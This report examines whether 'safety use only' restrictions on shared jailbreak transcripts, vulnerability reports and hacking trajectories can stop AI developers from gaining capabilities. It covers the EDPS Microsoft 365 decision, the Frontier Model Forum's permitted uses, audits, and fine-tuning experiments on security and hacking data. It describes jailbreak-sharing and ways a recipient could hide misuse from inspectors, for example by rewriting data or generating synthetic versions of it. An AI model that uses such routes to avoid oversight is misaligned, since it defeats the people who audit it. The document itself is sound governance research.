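# Can purpose restrictions keep shared safety data from improving capabilities?

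## What a purpose restriction on safety data is

Companies that build large AI models search them for dangerous flaws, and some have begun to share what they find with competitors. They attach a purpose restriction, a condition that the recipient may use the material only for safety. Suppose one developer sends a rival 1,000 transcripts of successful jailbreaks, conversations in which a tester got a model to do something its developer had trained it to refuse. The agreement reads "for safety use only". The rival can use the transcripts to protect its own model against the same attacks. It could also use them, on purpose or by accident, to improve its model's general capabilities, which would help it compete with the developer that shared them.

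A purpose restriction is a term in a contract, order or law that lets a recipient use data only for stated purposes. Safety data is the material that people make to find or fix risks in AI models. It includes jailbreak transcripts, vulnerability reports, findings about dangerous capabilities and the test sets behind those findings. The sender worries that the recipient may use this data to improve a model's general capabilities, meaning its skill at tasks outside safety, such as coding, mathematics and reasoning. Developers measure that skill with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule.

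A thousand conversations is very little text compared with what a model is first trained on, but it is a reasonable amount for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Some transcripts are also very detailed, because if the tester attacked a model that was operating a computer by itself, the file may hold a trajectory, the full record of the model's steps on a task, including its reasoning, its commands and their results.

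### Four routes to a more capable model

Training on the data can teach a skill that carries over to other work. Suppose the rival fine-tunes its model to recognise an attack spread across a long, rambling conversation. The model must learn to keep track of what a user wants over many turns, which is useful in ordinary work too. Vulnerability reports probably carry more of this risk than jailbreaks do, since a trajectory in which a model finds and exploits a flaw in a program also shows how to read unfamiliar code. Experiments would be needed to measure the gains. A company that keeps orderly records will have a list of the datasets used in the training run, logs of the run, and saved copies of the model from before and after. An inspector who could see all of these could often establish that the transcripts were used. This is harder if someone first rewrote the transcripts or had a model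 produce similar ones, because the file used in training then differs from the one the sender supplied.

Distillation is a separate danger. It means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A transcript holds both the tester's prompts and the answers from the sender's model. If the sender's model is stronger, training on those answers teaches the recipient's model to imitate it. Successful jailbreaks add to the danger because in them the model answered instead of refusing. Distillation leaves the same training records as before, and may also leave a trace in the new model's behaviour, such as borrowed phrases or characteristic mistakes. A sender can largely prevent distillation by sending only the prompts, but then the recipient cannot see what an attack extracted or judge how serious it was.

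The recipient can also keep the transcripts out of training and use them as a test, running the 1,000 attacks against sixteen candidate versions of its model and keeping the version that does best. Choosing one version out of sixteen passes on at most four bits of information (log₂ 16 = 4), too little for anyone to recover the transcripts from the finished model. Yet the choice may decide between whole training methods, and a team can repeat it every week. With jailbreaks, the choice mostly favours a model that refuses well. But if the test set consists of hacking tasks, the product team can learn which version is better at programming from the same scores that alarm the safety team. A log of the test runs, if the recipient keeps one, would show dates, versions and scores, all consistent with safety testing. It would not show why the team chose a particular version, which may be recorded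 in a meeting note or not written down at all.

Finally, people can learn from the data by reading it. A researcher might see that a tester got round a model's refusals by splitting a task into small, harmless-looking steps, and realise that the same trick would help a model through long programming jobs. Or the researcher might study the reasoning in a trajectory and guess something about how the rival trains its models. An access log can show who opened the file but not what they learned, and they can't forget it on request.

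The recipient holds nearly all of these records. The sender sees them only if the recipient agrees to show them or somebody has the power to compel disclosure.

### Breach, side effect and remedy

If a rival releases a much better coding model six months after receiving a company's transcripts, the company will suspect that the transcripts had something to do with it. This suspicion combines three questions that need different evidence.

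An investigator determines whether the recipient used the data outside the permitted purpose by comparing the recipient's records with the wording of the restriction. A permitted use may still raise general capabilities. Testing for that means training the same model with and without the data and comparing the benchmark scores, which requires no finding of fault. Whether anything can be done about misuse or a capability gain depends on what the contract provides and what powers a regulator or court has.

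Compliance with the restriction does not determine whether capabilities improve. If the rival trains its model to refuse the 1,000 attacks and its coding score rises as a by-product, it has kept its promise, but the sender's competitive position has still weakened. The rival can also break its promise and gain nothing, for example if an engineer adds the transcripts to a coding run and the score does not change. Whether a benchmark score rises or stays flat is therefore weak evidence of whether the company kept its promise.

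The sender's remedies also differ between the two cases. If the recipient breaches the restriction, the sender can ask for damages, deletion of the data or an end to the sharing. If permitted use improves capabilities, the recipient has broken no term, because a purpose restriction on its own limits what people use the data for, not the effects of that use. To protect against such gains, the sender has to agree stricter terms beforehand, such as a ban on all training, or decide not to send the data.

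### Purpose limitation in data protection law

Promises of this type have their longest history in European privacy law. Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, sets out the principle of purpose limitation. An organisation may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and it must not process the data further in ways incompatible with them.

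The principle requires an organisation to fix its purposes by the time it collects the data, in enough detail that an outsider can tell which uses they cover. It may then use the data for a new purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the original one, the person the data is about consents, or a specific law allows it. To judge compatibility, it considers factors such as the link between the two purposes, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption. The organisation that decides why and how to process the data, which the law calls the controller, bears the burden of proof. A company that handles data on the controller's behalf, called a processor, may act only on the controller's documented instructions.

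Most jailbreak transcripts contain little about identifiable people, so the GDPR will seldom apply to them. The GDPR also allows new uses that are compatible with the original purpose, which a sharing agreement that says "only" does not. But regulators have spent years working out how precisely someone must state a purpose before anyone can check it, and safety data raises the same problem.

### The Microsoft 365 decision

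The European Commission uses Microsoft 365 for its office work. Its contract of May 2021 made the Commission the controller (the sender, in the terms used above) and Microsoft's Irish subsidiary the processor (the recipient). EU institutions have their own data protection regulation, with a purpose limitation rule worded the same as the GDPR's, and their own regulator, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). After an investigation of almost three years, the EDPS (2024) found that the Commission had broken that rule because it had never specified what Microsoft could do with which data.

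The problem with the Commission's contract was in the purposes it permitted. Microsoft could process data to "provide" its services, which the contract defined as delivering their functions, "troubleshooting" and "ongoing improvement". Ongoing improvement included improvements to "user productivity" and "efficacy". The contract did give the Commission audit rights. The EDPS had criticised an earlier version in 2020, and it welcomed the detailed audit provisions that the parties had since added. The contract also prohibited Microsoft from using the data for advertising or user profiling without the Commission's instructions.

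The EDPS could not tell from the text whether "improving productivity" included measuring how long employees spent in meetings. When the Commission asked Microsoft what the words meant, Microsoft replied that they referred to the general notion they depict. The Commission later gave the EDPS a fuller explanation, about security, efficient computing and better interfaces. The EDPS answered that an explanation in a letter to a regulator does not bind Microsoft, and that it suggested more specific wording had been possible.

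The Commission and Microsoft read "troubleshooting" in their contract differently. The Commission took it to cover only the services it subscribed to. Microsoft had written in a letter that it was "a more general reference, applying to other Online Services as well". The EDPS took this to mean that Microsoft believed it could use the Commission's data to repair products the Commission did not buy. An auditor who found such a use in the logs would have had no agreed standard for deciding whether it was a breach.

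The contract was also unclear about AI. In its preliminary assessment, the EDPS thought the definitions were too broad to tell whether Microsoft could train machine learning systems on the data. Microsoft replied that data analytics was not a separate purpose but "a computing mechanism" that could support the agreed ones. The EDPS did not accept this, and held that the stated purpose must mention AI or data analytics if the processing involves either. An AI developer could make Microsoft's argument about jailbreaks, by saying that training on them is just a technique and safety is the purpose.

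The EDPS also wanted to know what the data was. Microsoft's systems log what users do, but Microsoft would not publish an inventory of the logs' contents, saying this would expose its technology to competitors and help attackers. It offered excerpts instead, which the EDPS called a selected snapshot from which nobody could infer the rest. The EDPS reasoned that without knowing which types of data served which purposes, neither it nor the Commission could assess whether the processing was lawful, and the Commission could not have judged whether any further use was compatible with the original purpose. When a restriction leaves such gaps, the recipient can fill them in and so write part of its own restriction.

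Microsoft objected that a customer cannot sensibly instruct a cloud provider in how to run its core business, and that no fixed contract can keep up with security measures that keep changing. The objection has some force for safety data, where new attacks appear constantly and a narrow list of permitted defences would soon be out of date. The EDPS conceded that no contract can foresee every situation, but it still required a purpose clear enough for both parties and the regulator to understand in the same way, with a procedure for amending it as things change. It also had precedents on the word "safety" itself. European data protection authorities had already judged "IT-security purposes" too vague, and had said the same of "safety and security" in a case about WhatsApp.

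The regulator faulted the Commission for a contract under which it could not rule out that Microsoft was training a model on its data or selling the data to advertisers. It did not find that Microsoft had done either. It gave the Commission until 9 December 2024 to correct the problems. The Commission and Microsoft each challenged the decision in court, according to heise online's news report *Microsoft 365*, but the Commission also began complying.

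The EDPS closed the case in July 2025. Its head, Wiewiórowski (2025), accepted in the letter *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission’s use of Microsoft 365* that the Commission had now specified the types of data and the purposes, given binding instructions to Microsoft and its subcontractors, and taken steps to keep the terms accurate if Microsoft changed the service. He based this on documents that the Commission had submitted, and some of the measures were still only scheduled. The Commission had therefore set terms that an audit could check against, but the letter reports no inspection of what Microsoft's systems were doing with the data.

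The investigation took more than four years to get that far, and the EDPS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) cites the case as an example of how such work strains its limited staff. The EDPS had statutory powers to demand evidence, and it was dealing with a public institution and a contract that already provided for audits. A developer that has sent jailbreaks to a rival has only the rights in its agreement.

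"For safety use only" would fail the EDPS's standard. A checkable term would list specific acts. It would allow the recipient to run the prompts against its own models and train a filter on them, forbid using the prompts or anything generated from them in any other training run, and require a record of where each file went. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, has at least written a list of permitted uses into its members' sharing agreement. Even a well-drafted list would do little to control what a researcher learns from reading the file.

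## The Frontier Model Forum agreement and its list of permitted uses

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI work together on safety. In March 2025 all six, which compete to sell AI models, signed an agreement to exchange safety data. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the members' experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out what it should cover and which legal protections it needed. The Forum had also tried out briefings on material that members were publishing anyway, such as a set of jailbreaks from Anthropic. Anyone can use a published jailbreak for any purpose, but the agreement provides for confidential exchange, so members can attach conditions to what they send.

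The agreement covers information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (text or images crafted to make a model misbehave) and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data). Information about threats covers who is trying to break into or manipulate the models, and how. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human control.

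By February 2026 the members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used the exchange to write guidance and build evaluation datasets for "dual-use prompts", meaning requests about biology or cybersecurity that could come from a researcher or an attacker. It did not give figures for how much the members had shared, name the senders, or explain whether a "jailbreak repository" holds whole transcripts or short descriptions of attacks. The format affects the sender's risk, because a rival can train a model on 1,000 full transcripts much more easily than on a page summarising them.

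### The nine permitted uses

Members may use the information they receive only for nine categories of purposes, which the Forum published in May 2026. The table summarizes the Forum's descriptions in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) and lists the ordinary company work that most resembles each category.

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do | Similar ordinary work |
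|---|---|---|
| Threat Detection and Security | Improve threat detection and build profiles of attackers | Corporate security, blocking fraud |
| Safe Development of Models | Guide "safety-specific" development, including with synthetic data for fine-tuning | Fine-tuning a model to suit customers |
| Incident Response | Plan for safety and security incidents | Planning for outages |
| Model Evaluations | Inform benchmarks and red-teaming that find and reduce risks | Measuring which version of a model codes best |
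| Safeguards | Improve defences against known attacks | Cleaning training data, making a model more reliable |
| Safety Research | Advance safety research and enable "independent capability and safety evaluations" | Research on training and testing models |
| Safety Guidance Development | Inform internal policies and compliance procedures | Writing other company policies |
| Monitoring and Detection Systems | Detect odd behaviour, unauthorised access and misuse | Finding out why a product fails |
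| Vulnerability Assessments | Find and fix security gaps in the recipient's own systems | Debugging software |

The list is far more specific than "for safety use only", and it gives an auditor somewhere to start. But its limits still depend largely on what "safety" means. The descriptions of threat detection, safeguards and monitoring all restrict use to "safety and security purposes", and European data protection authorities found nearly the same phrase too vague in the WhatsApp case. The agreement's clauses may be tighter than the Forum's short descriptions of them.

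An outsider could recognise incident response and safety guidance fairly easily. Both produce documents that an inspector can read, and neither requires training a model on the data.

Threat detection is also fairly easy to recognise. Much of the material consists of indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses or file names that show an attack has taken place. If a company loads these into its firewall, the firewall's configuration will show it, and they would teach a language model almost nothing. Vulnerability assessments are harder to judge. A company might want to train a model on a rival's vulnerability reports so that the model can search the company's own software for similar flaws. The published description does not make clear whether a member may do this. If it may, the limit to the company's "own systems" restricts which software the company can search with the model,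 but the model keeps its skill at finding bugs, and the company could later sell it as a coding assistant.

To check whether a company used shared jailbreaks only for safeguards, an inspector would want to know which model it trained on them. Many developers screen requests with a filter, a separate and usually smaller model. If the company trained only the filter on the jailbreaks, the inspector could easily distinguish that use from product development in the training records. The company could instead train its main model to resist the attacks, which would make the distinction harder because the safeguard and the product would be the same model. Defences against data poisoning raise a similar difficulty, since a tool that finds poisoned documents in a training set may also find junk, and removing junk tends to produce a more capable model.

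Monitoring overlaps with product work later, once customers are using the model. Suppose a system raises an alert when an AI agent deletes the wrong files. The cause could be an attacker or a mistake by the model, and the company will want to fix the problem in either case. An inspector could confirm that engineers had used the shared data to build the alert, but could not easily tell which of the resulting fixes were security repairs and which were product improvements.

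### Training, testing and research

The "Safe Development of Models" category offers the most direct route to a better model. It lets a recipient generate synthetic data, which is training material that a model writes, and fine-tune on it "to address known safety gaps". The category clearly permits the rival that receives 1,000 jailbreak transcripts to have its own model write 50,000 variations on the attacks, pair each with a safe answer, and train on the result. This is a sensible way to use the transcripts, since training on 1,000 fixed examples may teach a model to refuse only those examples.

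The resulting training file differs from what the sender supplied, and it may not look much like safety data either. Developers who train a model to refuse attacks commonly mix in harmless requests with helpful answers, because otherwise the model refuses too much. An inspector could find thousands of ordinary conversations about programming or chemistry homework in the file, and the company could justify all of them as part of the safety work. To judge that claim, the inspector would need to know how the company chose the mixture and whether the helpful answers were better or more numerous than the safety work required.

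The phrase "known safety gaps" is also open to disagreement. Writing software with security holes is a safety gap, and closing it makes a model a better programmer. Losing track of instructions during a long task and doing something destructive is also a safety gap, and closing it makes an agent better at long tasks. A company could fix either gap in good faith and end up with a more competitive product. It could also set out to improve the product and later describe the work as a safety fix.

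The Forum's description also doesn't specify whether the restriction still applies to synthetic data after a member has made it. If it doesn't, a recipient could produce the 50,000 examples for a safety run in March and reuse them in a general training run in June.

The limit on "Model Evaluations" depends on intent. A recipient may use shared information to build automated benchmarks, but only for "identifying and mitigating" risks. As with the hacking tests described earlier, people can use the same scores for different purposes. A security researcher may use them to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, but a product manager may not use them to pick the model that programs best.

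The company could keep the scores away from product staff and log who opens them, and an inspector could check both measures. The separation could never be complete, because safety tests are supposed to influence which version a company releases. Whoever makes that decision has to know both the model's hacking score and its usefulness to weigh one against the other.

"Safety Research" has the loosest description on the list. Unlike most of the others, it has no "only" or "limited to", and it explicitly includes "capability" evaluations. Including them makes sense, because developers need to know what a model can do before they can judge whether it is dangerous. But safety research has also produced very useful commercial methods. Researchers concerned with safety did much of the early work on training models from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns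 to produce the kind people prefer. This method later helped turn language models into popular chatbots. An inspector reviewing the work in its first year would have had good reason to classify it as safety research.

The word "independent" also makes it unclear who may hold the data. It could refer to evaluations by outside testers, in which case a member might pass a rival's material to a third party, or to tests that each company runs without relying on the others.

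For most of the nine uses, an outsider could probably verify that a company did the work it describes. Showing that the data was used for nothing else would require records of where each file went, what people generated from it and who saw the results.

### Audits, logs and penalties

In its public descriptions of the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum does not mention audits, logs of how members use the data, penalties for misuse, or anyone who would decide a dispute. In its February update, it refers to "protocols and policies" and to a "legal and technical infrastructure" for secure and confidential exchange. These terms could equally describe a detailed register of who received which file or an encrypted server with a confidentiality clause.

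The Forum has not published the agreement, so it may contain terms of this kind. Lawyers for six large companies probably discussed the consequences of misuse during their year of work on a confidential exchange. If the agreement is a binding contract, a member could also sue for breach even without a penalty clause. The Forum calls the agreement "voluntary", but this probably means that no member has to send anything, since the Forum also writes that recipients may apply what they receive "only within defined categories".

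The members can also enforce the agreement informally. Each one both sends and receives data, so a company that misused a rival's jailbreaks would risk receiving no more. This works well against a breach that others are likely to notice, such as a leak, but much less well against a company quietly adding the jailbreaks to a training run, because the other members may never find out.

A study of earlier promises shows that the public record can settle little about whether AI companies keep them. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including one to share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed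 by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. The six Forum members had the six highest scores, each at least 60%.

Those scores are an encouraging sign of the members' openness, but they are not evidence that the members respect limits on shared data. They predate the Forum agreement, and companies got points only for published evidence, so a company that kept a promise privately scored zero. Nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state both a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. The Forum's published list goes a good way towards stating specific goals. For "Safe Development of Models", the evidence might be a register of every training run that used shared data or anything made from it.

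### Why members accept limits

A company that sends a jailbreak transcript gives away some of its work. The Forum says its arrangements protect intellectual property but has not published how. A purpose restriction is one obvious part of that protection, because it lets a company warn its competitors about an attack without giving them permission to use the material however they like.

The Frontier Model Forum says the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if participants fear competitive disadvantage, legal liability or regulatory penalties. Members accept limits on the information they receive so that others will accept limits on the information they send. The Forum also advises against designing exchanges that trigger a duty to report to regulators, since companies would then share less. Audits could also discourage sharing if their findings went straight to the government.

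Antitrust law, which protects competition between companies, gives members a further reason to restrict the exchange. The main US provision, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. An exchange of jailbreaks would most likely fall under the rule of reason. A narrow list of safety uses helps the companies argue that they are fixing a shared danger and still competing on their products.

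The companies have had less official guidance on this since December 2024, when the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Those guidelines included "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to harm competition. Felstead worries that fear of an investigation may deter companies from sharing information even when a court would allow it. He points to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as a possible model, because it exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats for cybersecurity purposes. He sees some merit in the argument that the act already covers AI developers, but would prefer an explicit exemption. Such an exemption depends on the purpose of the sharing, so companies that relied on it would have a legal reason to write down what the data is for.

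The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, still regarded the law as unsettled in June 2026. He told a congressional subcommittee that sharing within the industry depends on clear guidance about antitrust and export control law, and that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

Antitrust law may explain why members agree to restrict uses, but it gives them little help in enforcing the restriction. The law is meant to keep companies competing, and a rival that secretly used shared transcripts to build a better coding model would be competing harder. Enforcement could also create an antitrust problem, because a sender that inspected the rival's training records would see which products the rival was preparing and how. This is a good reason to have an independent auditor inspect the records, report whether a breach occurred, and keep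 the rest confidential.

The Forum defends the agreement's narrow scope mainly on practical grounds. By focusing on a few well-defined risks, it can bring together the teams who work on them and give them information they can act on. A vague mandate tends to produce many low-value reports, while urgent information fails to reach the person who needs it. The argument is convincing about why engineers would keep taking part, but less reassuring about general capabilities, because data on a narrow subject can still be very instructive. "Capabilities of concern" includes offensive hacking and model autonomy, which both draw heavily on programming and long-range planning.

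### New members, a standards body and outside auditors

In February 2026 the Forum announced a pilot to extend the exchange to companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier AI developers. In May it added that it would explore "appropriate information sharing" with governments. A larger group would hear about more attacks, but each sender would also have to rely on more promises. Six companies that all share with one another make 30 pairs of sender and recipient (6 × 5), and ten would make 90. If a sender suspected that somebody had trained on its data, it would have more companies to consider, some of which it might hardly know.

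Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing their own standards body. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight and are modelling the body on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. They hope to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

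FINRA can inspect a broker's records and fine or expel a firm. An AI body with similar powers could examine how members used shared safety data, if its founders gave it that task. A government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA, so an AI body without government oversight would copy only part of the model. The AI body would also need the rest of the Forum's members to join. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

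The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI) offers the most immediate prospect of outside scrutiny. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. They promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

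The companies have since agreed on dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each is to hire an external auditor and form its internal team by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the technical controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The auditors' work has no deadline.

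As the accord is worded, auditors are not required to check how companies use shared data. They are to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). These controls track a model's capabilities and alignment (how far it behaves as its developers intend) in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and are meant to stop models from hacking other systems. They do not cover where a company got its training data or what the company promised the sender. A company could therefore meet every commitment in the accord and still train its coding model on jailbreaks that a rival shared.

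An auditor who checks how a company monitors its models during training may well see some of the relevant records. To look for misuse, the auditor would also need the Forum agreement and a list of the files the company had received. Even then, coverage would be uneven, because Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but did not sign the accord, while Nvidia and xAI signed the accord but are not Forum members.

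The accord also does not specify who may act as an auditor or what counts as independence, an omission Desai (2026) criticises in *Schellman CEO*. Her firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but her warning about scope also applies to shared safety data. If an auditor agrees to examine only a few controls, customers may take a favourable report as approval of the whole system. A company that had sent jailbreaks to a rival could make the same mistake if the audit did not cover them. The companies could use the internal standards due in January to add a control for outside data, such as a register linking each file received under a purpose restriction to the training runs and tests that used it.

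## Experiments on whether training on safety data raises general capabilities

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement lets a company fine-tune its model on shared data to close "known safety gaps". The company that sent the data will want to know whether this also makes the model better at ordinary work. In the experiments below, researchers trained models on similar kinds of public material, not on data that one developer had sent to another under a purpose restriction. The effects ranged from a useful gain in coding skill to the loss of about two-thirds of a model's reasoning score.

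### Training a model to write secure code

AI systems that write software often produce programs that work as requested but contain security holes. In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to train Qwen 3.5 35B, a medium-sized model that anyone can download and retrain, to avoid these holes. Their work closely resembles the fine-tuning that the Forum agreement permits.

The researchers had a stronger model, MiniMax M2.7, attempt 240 programming tasks 20 times each. Some tasks involved adding a feature to an existing program, and others involved writing the server side of a web application. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen on the trajectories whose programs passed both functional and security tests.

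The full training mix had 1,648 examples. In 505 of them, MiniMax had received only a general reminder to follow good security practice, and in 938 the prompt named the type of flaw to avoid. The rest taught narrower skills: 95 were predictions of which flaws a feature was likely to have, and 110 contained a test that could distinguish a vulnerable program from a secure one.

The researchers then trained the resulting model further in two ways. One version was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model's own attempts when the code worked and was secure. The other also learned from a copy of itself that could see detailed hints about the security risks in each task.

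They measured ordinary programming with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects. The table also gives results on BaxBench, a set of security-sensitive web programming tasks. These results count every program that worked, whether or not it was secure.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (% solved) | BaxBench (% working) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B, original | 60.9 | 32.9 |
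| Fine-tuned on the 1,648 examples | 65.0 | 36.5 |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 63.4 | 41.1 |
| Fine-tuned, then security hints | 64.7 | 38.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 (the teacher) | 73.8 | 58.2 |

All the trained versions beat the original on general coding. The best gained 4.1 percentage points, which means it solved about 20 more problems out of 500. Each Qwen score is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of at most 1.5 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the gain.

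The whole improvement on SWE-bench came from the first stage, in which Qwen imitated MiniMax. Each later stage made Qwen's programs more secure on at least one of two held-out security benchmarks, but Qwen's general coding score stayed level or fell slightly. This is one reason to suspect that the gain came more from imitating MiniMax than from the data being about security.

### The subject of the data and the model that produced it

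A comparison within the study makes it less likely that ordinary coding improved because the training mix included ordinary coding examples. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen on secure trajectories alone, and separately on a simple mixture of 1,670 examples, 544 of them ordinary. They tested both versions on new tasks from the two collections used in training. On the web application tasks, the share of working programs rose from 33.7% to 48.1% with secure trajectories alone and to 43.4% with the simple mixture. On the feature-writing tasks, it rose from 58.3% to 62.0% with secure trajectories alone but fell to 54.7% with the simple mixture. The code in the ordinary examples also had to pass security tests, so those examples were not purely ordinary coding data.

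Training on secure trajectories alone did not reliably improve security. The share of programs that were both working and secure rose from 18.5% to 27.9% on the web tasks but fell from 13.3% to 9.3% on the feature-writing tasks. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to copy how MiniMax made features work, without learning to look for risks. A company could therefore train only on security data, for a genuine security purpose, and improve a model's programming more reliably than its security. The researchers did not run this version on SWE-bench, so it is unknown how far the programming gain extends to general coding.

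The teacher model is a more serious confound. MiniMax scored almost 13 points higher than Qwen on SWE-bench, and imitating more than a thousand of its successful attempts would probably have helped Qwen even if the tasks had been unrelated to security. Commercial distillation campaigns rely on the same effect. To separate the teacher's influence from that of the security content, the researchers would have needed to train a version of Qwen on an equal number of MiniMax trajectories from non-security tasks.

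The researchers instead attribute the gain to the planning and testing habits that the security examples taught, and their results offer some support for this. The simple mixture was about the same size as the full mix and came from the same teacher, but it lacked the 205 examples of predicting flaws and writing tests. The full mix produced more working programs on both collections, by about 7 and 4 points, so the content of the examples evidently matters even when the teacher stays the same. But the researchers did not run the simple mixture on SWE-bench either.

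Some of the gain may also come from familiarity with the tools. Qwen used mini-swe-agent, a program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results, in both training and testing. A model that has seen this program used a thousand times may waste fewer steps.

The sender can remove the teacher's outputs from the file, which would help if a model learns the skill from those outputs. But if the model learns it from the security work itself, only a ban on training would protect the sender.

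The 4.1-point gain is also a poor guide to what a large developer would gain. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol already scores 96.2% on the same benchmark, which leaves almost no room for such an improvement, and any trajectories OpenAI received from a rival would come from a model of roughly equal strength. A smaller company that joined the exchange would be in a position more like Qwen's.

### Hacking trajectories

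Findings about dangerous capabilities may include full records of a model breaking into a system. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests how much a model learns from such records. The researchers had two openly available models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, attempt 658 capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a player attacks a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the records of 486 successful attempts.

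That is less than half the number of transcripts in the 1,000-jailbreak example, but fine-tuning still raised the largest student model, Qwen3-32B, from an average of 22.0% to 31.9% on three hacking benchmarks. Two smaller versions each gained 5.6 points. The largest model's score rose almost linearly as the researchers added trajectories, so more data would probably have raised it further.

The researchers tested only hacking, so the study does not show whether the models also became better at general coding. Some carry-over is plausible, because the puzzles also require a model to write short programs and recover from failed attempts. However, a related study of the reverse effect gives reason for caution. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter model that had already been fine-tuned on general software engineering trajectories. It averaged 12.7% on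 the hacking benchmarks, compared with 23.2% for the model it was built from. The fine-tuning had apparently lowered its hacking score by almost half, perhaps because it had become used to different tools and formats.

The CTF-Dojo experiment also partly measures the teacher's influence. The largest student scored 31.3% when trained only on DeepSeek-V3's trajectories and 29.4% when trained only on Qwen3-Coder's. DeepSeek-V3 also scored higher than Qwen3-Coder on its own, 30.3% against 24.5%. But Qwen3-Coder's student outscored it by almost five points, which imitation alone does not explain. The researchers had discarded failed attempts and given the teachers hints from published solutions, so the training data was better than the teachers' usual work. Collections of successful jailbreaks are selected in a similar way, because testers keep the attacks that worked.

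Zhuo and colleagues avoided models from OpenAI and Anthropic because of restrictions on using proprietary models for distillation, so their experiment can't show how much a student would learn from the strongest teachers. A trajectory that one of these companies shared through the Forum would contain outputs from the kind of model the experiment left out.

A sender might try to reduce the risk by sending a written report of an attack instead of the trajectory. Cyber-Zero suggests that this gives limited protection. The researchers started with 6,188 written solutions to hacking puzzles and had no access to the original software. One copy of DeepSeek-V3 played the hacker. Another copy could read the solution and played the computer, making up plausible responses to each command. Training on 9,464 such trajectories raised Qwen3-32B's average hacking score by 11.4 points, to 33.4%.

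A company that received detailed vulnerability reports could do the same. It would need a capable model of its own to write the trajectories, and probably many more reports than a rival would send. The invented trajectories were also much less efficient, since the team used almost 20 times as many trajectories as the CTF-Dojo experiment used, for a slightly larger gain.

### Refusals

Developers often pair each jailbreak with a refusal and train the model to give that refusal. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Tax* that this kind of training can make a model much worse at reasoning. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers, on 1,000 harmful questions. In their DirectRefusal dataset, every question came with the same kind of short, fixed reasoning followed by a refusal.

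The share of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but the model's average on three mathematics and science benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. This was lower than the 40.8% the underlying model had scored before it was trained to reason. The model had probably learned to cut its thinking short on every subject. A second dataset, SafeChain, contains longer reasoning about each request. It lowered the average only to 56.3%, but left the share of harmful answers at 30.8%.

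Later studies disagree about how much of this loss a developer can avoid. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) fine-tuned two smaller reasoning models on STAR-1, a dataset of about 1,000 examples with carefully filtered reasoning about safety. Across four reasoning benchmarks, one model's average stayed at 54.5% and the other's rose from 67.7% to 68.1%. Fine-tuning on another safety dataset, R2D-R1, lowered the averages to 50.6% and 59.9%. These results suggest that well-made refusal data may do little harm to reasoning.

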